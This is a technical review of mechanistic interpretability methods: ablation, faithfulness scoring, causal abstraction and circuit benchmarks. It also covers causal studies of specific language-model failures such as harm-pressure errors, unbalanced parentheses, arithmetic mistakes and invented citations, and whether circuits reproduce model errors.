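Ahmad and colleagues describe each replacement value in an ablation as a dose of the original signal. Take two prompts that differ only in the property under study, and let m be the midpoint between a component's activations on them. If the component's normal value on one prompt is a and the researcher replaces it with v, the dose is:

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

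A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the other prompt's signal. Suppose the component has an activation of 11 on a true statement and 9 on a false one, so m = 10. Setting the activation to 10 gives a dose of 0 on both statements. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −10 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and makes it ten times as strong as a natural swap would. On the false statement the dose is +10, which makes the signal ten times as strong instead of removing it. Averaging the results of these opposite interventions would make no sense.

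The dose from mean ablation is near 0 on average, but it can be large for a pair of prompts whose activations barely differ. Ahmad and colleagues vary the dose deliberately and report the whole response. They trust the straight-line relationship only for doses between −1 and 1, the range the component normally covers.

Even an average can be a value the model never produces. Mueller repeats Nanda's example of two neurons whose activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre, which no prompt produces. Copying values from real prompts avoids this problem for each component separately, but not for their combination. In the copying network, every number came from a real run, but the patch still set h₂ to 2.

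The choice of contrasting prompt also affects what the experiment measures. Replacing a name in the prompt with a random one tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than how it chooses between two names already in the sentence. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) makes this point, citing Miller and colleagues (2024). It introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which assigns each prompt a fixed contrasting prompt so that every method is used to answer the same question. The benchmark's four tasks are naming the indirect object, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science.

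The benchmark scores a circuit by its faithfulness:

f = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term is the logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the contrasting prompt's answer, and "empty" refers to the model with every component ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model and 0.5 for the empty one. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.9 has f = 2.4/3.0 = 0.8, and one with 3.8 has f = 1.1. A researcher looking for components that help with the task would prefer the second circuit, but one trying to reproduce what the model does would want f = 1. Earlier studies often mixed these aims. The benchmark reports a separate score for each aim, and averages over circuits of many sizes so that a method can't benefit from a convenient choice of size.

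On this benchmark, attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep were best at finding circuits. DAS was best at locating a given variable, such as which option is correct, while SAE features did no better than the raw entries of the activation vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz's work makes the success of DAS harder to interpret, since a method trained to change the output should do well when the score depends on changing the output. They reached their conclusion partly by re-examining CausalGym, an older benchmark on which DAS scored two to three times as high as patching the whole state.

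### Several explanations can pass the same test

Two researchers may avoid all these errors and still find different circuits. Suppose two connections carry the same signal and either is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this an OR gate and shows that the smallest faithful circuit needs only one connection from each gate. With ten such pairs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small circuits, all faithful but incomplete.

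In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common such ambiguity is. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. In statistical terms, the explanations were non-identifiable, meaning that the available data did not determine them uniquely. These results show that passing the standard tests does not guarantee a unique explanation. They don't show how many rival explanations a language model has, because listing every candidate is impossible for a large model.

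The strictest of these tests comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. The researcher writes down an algorithm and assigns each of its variables to a place in the network. For the name task, one variable could record whether the right answer is the first or the second name. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", its value is "first". The researcher changes it to "second" in the algorithm, which then outputs "John". The researcher then makes the matching change in the network, by patching in the corresponding activations from a prompt where the second name is right, and checks whether the network also answers "John". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. At 100%, the algorithm correctly predicts the network's answer for every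 swap tried.

The weakness lies in the freedom to choose where the variables are. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the assignment can be any reversible function of the activations, however complicated, then under mild conditions almost any algorithm fits almost any network. The idea behind the proof is to build the assignment as a lookup table:

1. Different prompts almost always produce different activations, so the activations identify the prompt. The table can therefore label each natural activation with the prompt and the value that the algorithm's variable would have on it.
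2. A swap combines one prompt's label with another prompt's value of the variable. If that combination differs from every natural one, the table has no entry for it yet.
3. Activation space contains endless unused points, and some of them lead the network to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The table assigns one of these points to each new combination.

Every swap that changes the variable now gives the right answer, but the table performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. The construction would work even if the network had not learned the task.

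Researchers can limit this freedom by allowing only simple assignments, such as the directions that DAS finds. They can also test the assignment on new kinds of prompts that a lookup table would not cover. Wu and colleagues report agreement of around 85% on such prompts for a simple reasoning task in Alpaca, a small chat model. Neither safeguard is complete. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues observed that even a linear assignment sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the network solved the task. This suggests the assignment had learned part of the task.

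The best-studied circuit shows that an explanation can identify the right components but the wrong algorithm. If GPT-2 small just dropped the repeated name, it should have no way to choose when both names occur twice. Yet it usually still ranked the right name higher on the prompts about Mary's good day. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2024 study of prompt variants on which the proposed algorithm should fail. On those variants, the model reused every head in the circuit and only added connections from the input. The same study found that mean ablation can make a circuit look better at the task than the full model, so the intervention can hide a gap in the explanation.

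In their dead-salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues conclude that an explanation is best treated as a simplified model built to answer a stated set of questions. On this view, two circuits can both be acceptable if they lead to the same answers to all the questions that matter. A developer who wants to repair an error would need to include questions about the repair, such as how it would affect responses to other prompts. Two circuits that predict the same behaviour on ordinary prompts may predict different effects from the repair, and trying it would then show which circuit to keep.

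### How much the prompts matter

Every measured effect is an average over a sample, and individual results can vary widely around it. McGrath and colleagues replaced a layer's output with its value on another prompt and found that the results depended heavily on the prompt chosen, so they averaged over 15 replacements. Averaging over n independent replacements divides the standard error by √n, so using 15 reduces it to about a quarter of the standard error for a single replacement. This makes the result for one test prompt more precise, but does not show how the effect varies between test prompts.

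On ordinary text, Rushing and Nanda found that removing a head from Pythia-410M could eliminate its whole contribution on one token and almost none of it on another. On some tokens, removing a head improved the prediction. This variation matters for explaining errors, which may occur on only a few prompts. A claim such as "later layers restore 70% of the loss" may be true on average but false for the failure under investigation.

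Repeating the analysis on fresh samples shows how stable a finding is. Gong and colleagues did this with four samples of name prompts, and their AUC of 0.941 varied by only about 0.004. All their prompts came from the same task, so this stability doesn't show whether the finding holds for other kinds of prompts. Mueller therefore recommends varied data that differ from the original prompts in controlled ways. Researchers who try many circuits and keep the best one also need to test it on prompts they didn't use to choose it, which is the purpose of the benchmark's private test set.

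### What a causal claim about a circuit has to state

"The S-inhibition heads cause the wrong name" is too vague to test. Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which they replaced these heads' output in GPT-2 small, supports a narrower claim:

| What to state | In this experiment |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Ordinary prompts with two names, one of them repeated |
| Contrast | The right name against the other name in the sentence |
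| Intervention | Replace the output of four heads with their output on sentences where the other person is the giver |
| Result | The average logit difference goes from 3.55 to −3.16 |

The claim also has to list the rival explanations that the experiment excludes. General damage to the model is unlikely here, because the patch almost completely reversed the preference. The researchers replaced the heads' whole output rather than training a direction to produce the effect. Self-repair could have reduced the effect, but it does not explain a reversal. The experiment does not exclude a different algorithm that uses the same heads, or a different cause for the errors that GPT-2 small makes without intervention.

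To support a claim about those errors, the researcher would have to copy the heads' output from the prompts about John's good day into the failing runs about Mary's. If the model still answered "John", the researcher would have to look for a second component with the same fault before ruling out the heads as a cause.

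## What have causal studies of particular failures found?

Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes answers a two-choice question correctly but gets it wrong when the user mentions a harmful purpose for the answer. Researchers at Anthropic call this effect harm pressure. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), they trace it to a single internal feature and show that suppressing the feature corrects most of the errors. Studies of other failures, such as unbalanced parentheses and invented facts, are less complete but suggest other kinds of cause.

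### A harmful purpose and a wrong answer

The researchers wrote 129 two-choice questions and paired each with a statement that the user intends harm. Haiku answered all 129 correctly without the statement but only 62 (48.1%) with it, so the statement triggers the errors.

A model that worked out each answer and then always gave the other one would score 0%. Haiku scored 48.1%, which is close to chance and suggests confusion more than deliberate reversal. But the score can't rule out that Haiku reversed its answer on half the questions and answered the other half normally.

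On ordinary multiple-choice questions, certain attention heads attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. The researchers call them answer selection heads. If we treat a head's queries and keys as sums of features, the match between them splits into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · kⱼ · wᵢⱼ

Here qᵢ is the strength of feature i at the position that is attending, kⱼ is the strength of feature j at the position it may attend to, and wᵢⱼ is a number fixed by the head's parameters. A pair of features increases attention if its w is positive and reduces it if its w is negative. Normally, w is positive between a query feature for needing a multiple-choice answer and a key feature that marks the correct answer.

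The researchers considered three explanations for the errors:

1. The harmful statement changes which answer the model represents as true.
2. The heads still select the right answer, but a later layer reverses the choice.
3. Features related to refusal stop the heads from selecting the right answer.

If the first explanation were right, the correct-answer feature would move to the wrong option under harm pressure. The feature weakened, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the right option. This is evidence against the first explanation for most of the questions, though it is correlational and depends on the feature's label being accurate. The researchers left the other 7% for later work.

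The heads gave the two options similar attention, often with slightly more on the wrong one. If a later layer had reversed the choice, they should still have attended mainly to the right option. They were therefore already passing the wrong letter forward before any later layer could reverse the choice.

The remaining possibility was interference from refusal, which the researchers tested by intervening. They focused on a feature that paired negatively with features on the answer options when Haiku answered wrongly. In other text, this feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers a harmless alternative, so they named it "refuse and redirect". Steering against it raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%, or 120 of the 129 questions. They got the same result when they changed only the queries of some middle-layer attention heads, so the feature must act largely through what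 those heads attend to, not just by making the model more or less willing to help.

This feature paired negatively with features that detect harm. Its interaction with the correct-answer feature, which the researchers had expected to be negative, was negligible. In one answer selection head, the interaction with the harm features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. This interaction can produce wrong answers only if the harm features are more active on the right option than on the wrong one, which is plausible because the right answer is the one a malicious user could use.

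### What the 93% does and does not establish

Negative steering can push a feature's strength below zero, which reverses its effect on attention instead of just removing it. In an invented example, the correct-answer signal adds 2 to the right option's score and 1 to the wrong option's, the harm features have strengths of 3 and 1, and their interaction with the refusal feature has a weight of −1.

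| Strength of the refusal feature | Score of the right option | Score of the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (natural) | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 0 (removed) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (steered negatively) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Removal restores the normal preference for the right option. Negative steering also makes harmful content attract attention. If the correct-answer signal added 1 to both options, removal would leave them tied at 1, but negative steering would still favour the right option by 4 to 2 because that option looks more harmful. Negative steering could therefore raise accuracy even if the model's normal way of choosing had not recovered.

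The experiment shows that the refusal feature strongly controls these errors. To find out whether the errors depend on it, researchers could set the feature to zero or to its average on harmless prompts. They could also steer the model against the feature on questions whose wrong answer is the more harmful one. If accuracy fell on those questions, the steering would be pushing the model toward harmful answers.

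According to the formula, suppressing the harm features on the right option should restore the right answer, but it did not do so consistently. Adding harm detection to the wrong option restored accuracy to 81%, though the researchers had to steer at more layers, and earlier ones, than for the refusal feature.

Anthropic suggests that many features across many layers may carry the harm signal. Suppressing one would then leave the rest in place, while adding a strong signal to the other option could outweigh them all. Parts of the activations that the features don't capture also interact with the refusal feature. The 81% result shows that an added harm signal can redirect the choice, but not that the harm feature Anthropic identified is necessary for the natural errors.

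The researchers used the same 129 questions to choose the refusal feature and to test it, so its effect on new questions may be smaller. They present the work as preliminary. The base model, which is Haiku before it was trained to act as an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements, so the failure arose in later training. The researchers don't know whether that training created the mechanism or extended one that already existed.

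### Sound components outvoted by faulty ones

In harm pressure, one signal interferes with another. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) propose a similar explanation for a simpler error, which is closing the wrong number of parentheses in code. For example, "print(str(str(123" needs three closing parentheses. The models they studied have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so a model has to choose the right token of the four. The researchers tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. All seven were almost perfect when the line needed one or two parentheses, but most did badly with three or four. The four GPT-2 models never got four right.

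The researchers looked at what each attention head and MLP neuron adds directly to the logits. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it raised the right token at least as much as the other three tokens, and called it sound if it was correct at least 70% of the time for more than one of the four lengths. Such components were rare. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, 27 met the 70% threshold for one length, six for two lengths and one for all four. That head was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%.

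Most components raised the scores of wrong tokens along with that of the right one. For example, one CodeLlama neuron has a negative activation when the line needs one parenthesis and a positive activation when it needs four. It can therefore promote the right token in both cases, but when it raises the score of the token for four, it also raises the score of the token for three. The model's choice depends on the sum of many such contributions.

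Rai and colleagues therefore tried to repair the models by strengthening the reliable components. Their method, RASteer, ranks components by how many lengths they handle and how reliably they promote the right token, then multiplies the output of the best ones by a number between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on every length, except GPT-2 small on four parentheses.

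The researchers strengthened the same heads for every prompt, and accuracy on one and two parentheses stayed high. If the heads simply favoured longer tokens, strengthening them would have lowered that accuracy, so they must carry information about how many parentheses the line needs. This is good evidence that most of the models contained the right signal but weighted it too weakly.

The evidence that faulty components cause the errors is weaker. Suppose the sound heads put the right token 3 points ahead and the other components lower its score by 4, so that it ends up 1 point behind. Doubling the sound heads' contribution would put the right token 2 points ahead. But it would do the same if the heads' signal were just weak and the other components simply had a fixed preference for shorter tokens. To test the explanation directly, researchers would have to ablate the supposedly faulty components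 on failing prompts and check whether the model then picks the right token.

The repair doesn't identify a unique cause either. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two separate sets of four heads brought accuracy to about 100%. Choosing heads by activation patching worked about as well as RASteer in models with over a billion parameters, but poorly in most smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening RASteer's ten best heads gave about 100% accuracy. Also strengthening five heads that patching had identified at earlier positions reduced accuracy to 4%, which shows that a component can be important for a task and still be a bad one to strengthen.

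Rai and colleagues checked for side effects by testing three of the models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, after strengthening 20 heads. CodeLlama solved one problem fewer, Pythia one more and Llama 2 nine more. Scores began to fall when the researchers strengthened more heads. The parentheses prompts all followed one artificial template, and the researchers accept that this may exaggerate how well the repair works.

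### Arithmetic without an algorithm

Some wrong answers may come from a computation that is only approximately right. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found no single procedure like the one children learn at school. Instead, many MLP neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of tokens for numbers in that range. The right answer gets the highest score because many of these neurons raise it.

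The study provides solid causal evidence about how the model gets arithmetic right. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of its correct answers. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. Ablating all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Ablating neurons for several applicable rules together reduced accuracy more than ablating the same number of neurons for other rules.

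Their evidence about wrong answers is only correlational. They compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, slightly more neurons applied to the failed prompts, whereas fewer should apply if the model failed because it lacked rules for some numbers. However, the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower on the failed prompts.

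That result comes close to restating the failure, because if these neurons produce most of the support for the right answer, that support will tend to be lower when the model answers wrongly. The comparison doesn't show why the neurons gave less support on those prompts, or what raised the wrong answer above the right one. The researchers also located the circuit using only prompts the model answered correctly, and Zhang and colleagues have found that circuits which reproduce a model's successes often fail to reproduce its errors.

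As a partial test, Rai and colleagues tried to repair arithmetic failures by using RASteer to strengthen 30 attention heads. Pythia-6.9b's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14.4% to 34.7%, so the model already had some useful signals that were weighted too weakly. Llama 3 8B improved by 6 points on multiplication and by 2 or less on the other operations. GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction.

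GPT-2 XL's addition and GPT-2 small's failure with four parentheses are the best candidates in these studies for a missing computation, but neither result proves that anything is missing. Restoring the right answer shows that the model had what it needed, but an intervention can also fail because it strengthened the wrong components. RASteer repaired GPT-2 Medium but not GPT-2 small, although both have about the same number of heads that handle four parentheses well, and Rai and colleagues could not explain the difference. A stronger test would be to supply the part thought to be missing. Baherwani and colleagues did something similar by copying attention patterns from a later version of a model into an earlier one, which brought out the name-tracking skill early.

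### A right result that arrives too late

A model can also compute the right result and fail to use it. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small models to check short solutions, such as one stating that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane therefore has 16 apples. The models usually accepted false solutions like this one, even though all four completed the same sums correctly every time when asked for the result.

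The researchers scored the models on pairs of solutions, one with an error and one without, and counted a pair only if the model judged both correctly:

| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in the sum and the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The models did much better when the two numbers in the solution disagreed. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to "consistency heads", attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the sum with those of the final answer. In one experiment, they ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts where the same error appeared twice, but replaced the attention patterns of six of these heads with patterns from prompts where the numbers disagreed. The model then detected many more of the errors. The researchers also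 multiplied the copied patterns by 3.1, which made the intervention stronger than a plain swap, so the improvement may overstate how much these heads normally control.

The correct sum seems to become available too late to help. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe could recover it reliably only from the higher layers, after the middle layers had already compared the digits.

To test this, the researchers took the residual stream at layer 22, where the correct sum was available, and added it to the stream at layer 1, one digit further on. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors improved by around 81%, which must mean percentage points. Its accuracy on errors in the sum alone did not fall much, so the intervention did not simply overwhelm the model's normal processing. Two other models also improved greatly, but Llama improved less.

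This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because making the information available earlier changed the outcome. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the sum, since the residual stream at layer 22 contains much other information. Adding only the direction that encodes the sum would be a cleaner test. The comparison between models is also inconclusive. If the timing explanation is right, a model that checks well should show some trace of the sum in its middle layers. Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2.5-Math both do, but Phi-3-Mini was the best at detecting repeated errors and Qwen2.5-Math was the worst.

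If the timing explanation is right, a model should judge the solution better after writing the sum out again, because it processes every written token from the first layer. Developers could try this without changing anything inside the model. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori and Mozer (2025) suggest that a related timing problem, which they compare to a race condition in software, causes errors in understanding context. For example, a model may say that John can use an ATM at the bank where he is fishing if it has not yet worked out that "bank" means a riverbank.

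### The right option and the wrong letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (*When Models Decide and When They Bind*, 2026) studied how Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B choose an option and produce its letter, mainly using 2,365 four-option school science questions. They trained probes to predict the winning option from the residual stream, first at the line break after the last option and then at the words that introduce the answer.

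In the original questions, the first option is always A and the second always B, so a probe that predicts the winning option could be detecting either its position or its letter. To separate the two, the researchers shuffled the letters and left the options in place. At the line break, the probe could then predict the winning option's position but not its letter. In the late layers, just before the answer, the pattern reversed. This suggests that the models choose an option first and then attach the letter, a step called binding.

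Causal evidence supports parts of this account. At the line break after each option, a direction in the activations indicates whether that option is correct. The researchers built pairs of prompts whose correct answers had different letters, and copied only the strength of this direction from one prompt to the other, between options with the same letter. This recovered 75–87% of the difference in the original letter's logit in Llama, and 38–45% in Qwen. The signals on individual options therefore affect the final choice.

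Copying the signal for the overall winner, by contrast, had a large effect only at the last token before the answer. Copying it at the line break after the last option had almost no effect, although a probe could read it there. The signal at the line break may record the decision in a form that later layers don't use.

Wong and colleagues studied how models answer these questions in general and did not count how many wrong letters come from each step. Their results do suggest how to diagnose a wrong letter. If the early signal points to the right option, the likely fault is binding; if it points to a wrong option, the model probably chose wrongly. More science training might correct a wrong choice but is unlikely to fix binding. A tester can get similar information by asking for the answer in words as well as by letter.

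### A familiar name with no facts behind it

When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Its reply to the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the test, was that it could not confidently name one. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to how familiar each name is to the model.

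Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever the model responds as an assistant. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. When the model recognises a name, features for known people and known answers suppress them, and the model answers. This usually works, because a model that recognises Michael Jordan also has the information that he played basketball. The mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. The "can't answer" features are then suppressed anyway, and the model produces a plausible guess.

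Haiku normally declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, since it has no information about him. When the researchers activated its known-answer features, it named an apparently random sport. On the Karpathy question, several of these features were weakly active without any intervention, and the model declined to answer when the researchers inhibited them strongly enough. These results suggest that recognition can be enough to produce an invented answer, and that it contributed to the one about Karpathy.

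As in the harm-pressure study, inhibiting the features went further than removing them, because the researchers set them to a negative multiple of their original value. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' natural activity, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Contrary to one prediction, activating the features for unknown names did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan.

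*Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models* (Ferrando, 2024), an earlier paper, supports the general idea. It describes SAE directions that indicate whether a model recognises a person or a film. Steering along them could make the model refuse questions about things it did know. Still, the account of naturally occurring invention in Haiku depends on one detailed example, and many more would be needed to show how often recognition is responsible.

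The model answers incorrectly because it lacks the fact and because a signal that normally indicates knowledge suppresses the refusal. Supplying the fact would correct the answer about Karpathy, but only a better match between recognition and knowledge would prevent similar errors about other people.

### What testers would have guessed

Testers who saw only the outputs would have reached some of these explanations and missed others:

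| Failure | A natural guess from behaviour | Where internal evidence points |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers under harm pressure | The model deliberately hides the answer | A refusal signal competes with answer selection |
| Unbalanced parentheses | The model can't count past two | The right signal is present but outweighed |
| Wrong sums | The model lacks rules for some numbers | Rules apply but give the right answer too little support |
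| Undetected errors in sums | The model only compares the two numbers | The right sum arrives too late for the check |
| Wrong letters | The model doesn't know the answer | Either the choice or the binding may be at fault |
| Invented papers | The model guesses when a name is familiar | Recognition suppresses the default refusal |

The guess about undetected errors can be made from behaviour alone. The models could do the sums, but they noticed errors mostly when the two numbers disagreed, so they were evidently comparing numbers instead of recalculating. Internal analysis showed why and suggested a repair. Testers could also have discovered the effect of familiar names by asking about people of varying fame, but this would not have shown that refusal is the default.

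The parentheses study shows most clearly that a behavioural score can suggest the wrong cause. GPT-2 XL already contained heads that could solve the task, and strengthening ten of them was enough to fix the failure. A developer who saw only the score of 0% would probably have assumed the model lacked the ability and added training examples.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one estimating the sum and another working out its last digit. When they asked how it got 95, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A tester who believed that description would look for mistakes in carrying, but the researchers found no sign of carrying in the model's computation.

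## Do circuits that reproduce correct answers also explain errors?

Researchers usually judge a circuit by disabling the rest of the model and checking how well the circuit still does the task. A good score suggests that the circuit contains what the model needs to succeed, but it is weak evidence about why the model sometimes fails. If some of the disabled components push the model toward wrong answers, the circuit will answer correctly on prompts the model gets wrong. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how often circuits make the same errors as the models they come from.

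### Scoring successes and failures separately

The model and the circuit each choose from a fixed list of answers, such as the two names in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues compare the two choices separately on the prompts that the model gets right and on those it gets wrong:

- Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives.
- Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers for which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

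A circuit that fails to reproduce a model's error must be giving the right name if there are only two to choose from, but with a longer list it may be giving either the right name or a different wrong one.

GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, along with circuits from three automatic methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps each removal that barely changes the output. EAP-IG ranks connections by attribution patching with integrated gradients. Edge Pruning trains a gate on every connection and closes as many as it can. All three methods try to match the model's probabilities for the next token, whether or not its answer is right. These are the results under mean ablation:

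| Circuit | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (26 heads) | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC (402 connections) | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (6,498 connections) | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (256–268 connections) | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Faithfulness here compares the circuit's average logit difference with the full model's, with 1 meaning they are equal. The average hides the gap between them on the model's errors because the model gets 99.1% of the prompts right. The manual circuit makes the same choice as the model on about 98.8% of prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model more often, on 99.1% of prompts, without reproducing any of its errors.

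The manual circuit also misses 0.5% of the model's right answers, or about 500 prompts in 100,000. It shares only about 134 errors with the model, so roughly four in five of its errors are on prompts that the model gets right. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had earlier searched for the prompts on which this circuit and the model differ most. One version of the test took the replacement activations from prompts with the same place and object. In each of the ten worst cases in that version, the model gave the right name and the circuit repeated the giver's name.

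A circuit's faithfulness score can even rise because it leaves out the model's errors. The Edge Pruning circuit, which scores 1.486, favours the right name much more strongly than GPT-2 small does, and it reproduces the fewest of the model's errors among the four circuits.

The same thing can happen on a single prompt. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, describe a multiple-choice question on which a small Llama model gave the right option a probability 0.04 below the average of the wrong ones. A circuit gave it a probability 0.10 above that average, and the usual faithfulness score was 2.15. They propose a score that penalises deviations in both directions equally:

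1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − corrupted|, 1)

"Corrupted" is the model's own result on a version of the question without the key information, here −0.16. The deviation of 0.14 is larger than the model's gain of 0.12 over the corrupted question, so the new score is 0. This corrects the assessment on one prompt, but averaging such scores can still hide a gap when errors are rare.

### Where the gap narrows or disappears

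The Docstring task gives a small attention-only model a Python function and a half-written description of its arguments, and the model has to name the next argument. It chooses wrongly from 14 candidates on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues found a more mixed picture here:

| Circuit and ablation | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, mean | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
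| Manual, resample | 0.765 | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| EAP-IG, mean | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| EAP-IG, optimal | 1.043 | 89.9% | 60.0% |

Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduces the model's errors slightly better than its correct answers. It matches 69.4% of the model's wrong answers, whereas random guessing would match a particular wrong answer only one time in 14. This is the highest error agreement of the four, even though the circuit has the lowest faithfulness. Under optimal ablation, which uses trained constants as replacements, the same circuit's agreement on errors and on correct answers differs by 30 points, so the result depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit.

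The gap can narrow without the circuit improving. Switching the manual circuit from mean to resample ablation cuts its gap from 41 points to 8, almost entirely because the circuit then reproduces fewer right answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the figures for both right answers and errors, not just the difference. They also recommend plotting both figures for circuits of many sizes, since any gap must vanish once the circuit contains the whole model.

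### Three other explanations for the gap

A circuit can reproduce right answers better than wrong ones even when the data used to find it includes many errors. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 got 38.4% of the discovery questions wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Discovery methods may also miss the causes of errors when the data contains few of them. Only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find the name circuits were errors.

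Zhang and colleagues also ran ACDC on the name task with errors given half of the total weight. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the natural error rate, the new circuit would fail to reproduce about 31 more correct answers for every additional error it reproduced. Using 500 errors and 500 successes for discovery gave similar results, with 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement. The rarity of errors therefore explains part of the gap between error and correct agreement on this task, but a large gap remains after correcting for it.

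The model may also prefer the wrong name by only a small margin, such as 0.2 logits, which a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse. To test this, Zhang and colleagues looked for a right answer to pair with each of the 884 name errors, one that the model had preferred by nearly the same margin, and found one for 805 of them. In these pairs, the manual circuit reproduced 94.9% of right answers but 14.8% of errors. Inaccuracies that favoured neither name should have reversed right answers and errors about equally often, so this circuit must be biased towards the right name.

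Margins explain more in other cases. Matching on margin reduced the gap for the EAP-IG name circuit from 57 points to 40. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, the circuit with 2% of connections agreed with the model on 80.0% of correct answers before matching and 46.7% after, which is below its 54.9% agreement on errors. On the easier ARC questions, Gemma's circuits still had gaps of 15 to 21 points at three sizes after matching. The arithmetic result is inconclusive because only 20 of 56 errors had a match.

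A circuit that favours the right answer might need only a constant correction. On ARC-Challenge, adding a fixed amount to each answer letter's score helped a circuit from the small Qwen 2.5 model on 169 held-out questions. Error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. The circuit had apparently lost a general preference among letters more than anything specific to each question. A constant correction can also reproduce errors without explaining them, so any attempt to repair a circuit has to do better than this simple adjustment.

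### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then tried to extend the manual name circuit until it made the model's errors. They treated each attention head at each kind of position, such as the last word or the second mention of the giver, as a separate node. This gave them 3,574 possible additions. At each step, they used gradients to pick out promising nodes and tested combinations of them exactly, on 42,584 prompts with 463 errors. They kept the combination with the highest value of:

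error agreement − 8 × (excess loss of correct agreement) − λ × (nodes added)

The excess is any loss beyond half a percentage point, and λ sets the price of a larger circuit. After removing additions that turned out to be unnecessary, they had 63 new nodes, compared with 26 in the original. They tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 225 wrong:

| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Correct agreement |
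|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 (14.2%) | 99.34% |
| Original with a constant bias towards the giver | 46 (20.4%) | 98.93% |
| Original with random additions of the same structure (median) | 66 (29.3%) | not reported |
| Original with the 63 chosen nodes | 169 (75.1%) | 98.93% |

The random additions help a little, presumably because any addition brings the circuit closer to the full model, but the best of them reproduced only 93 errors. The bias control loses nearly as many correct answers as the extension but recovers only about a tenth as many additional errors. The 63 nodes must therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

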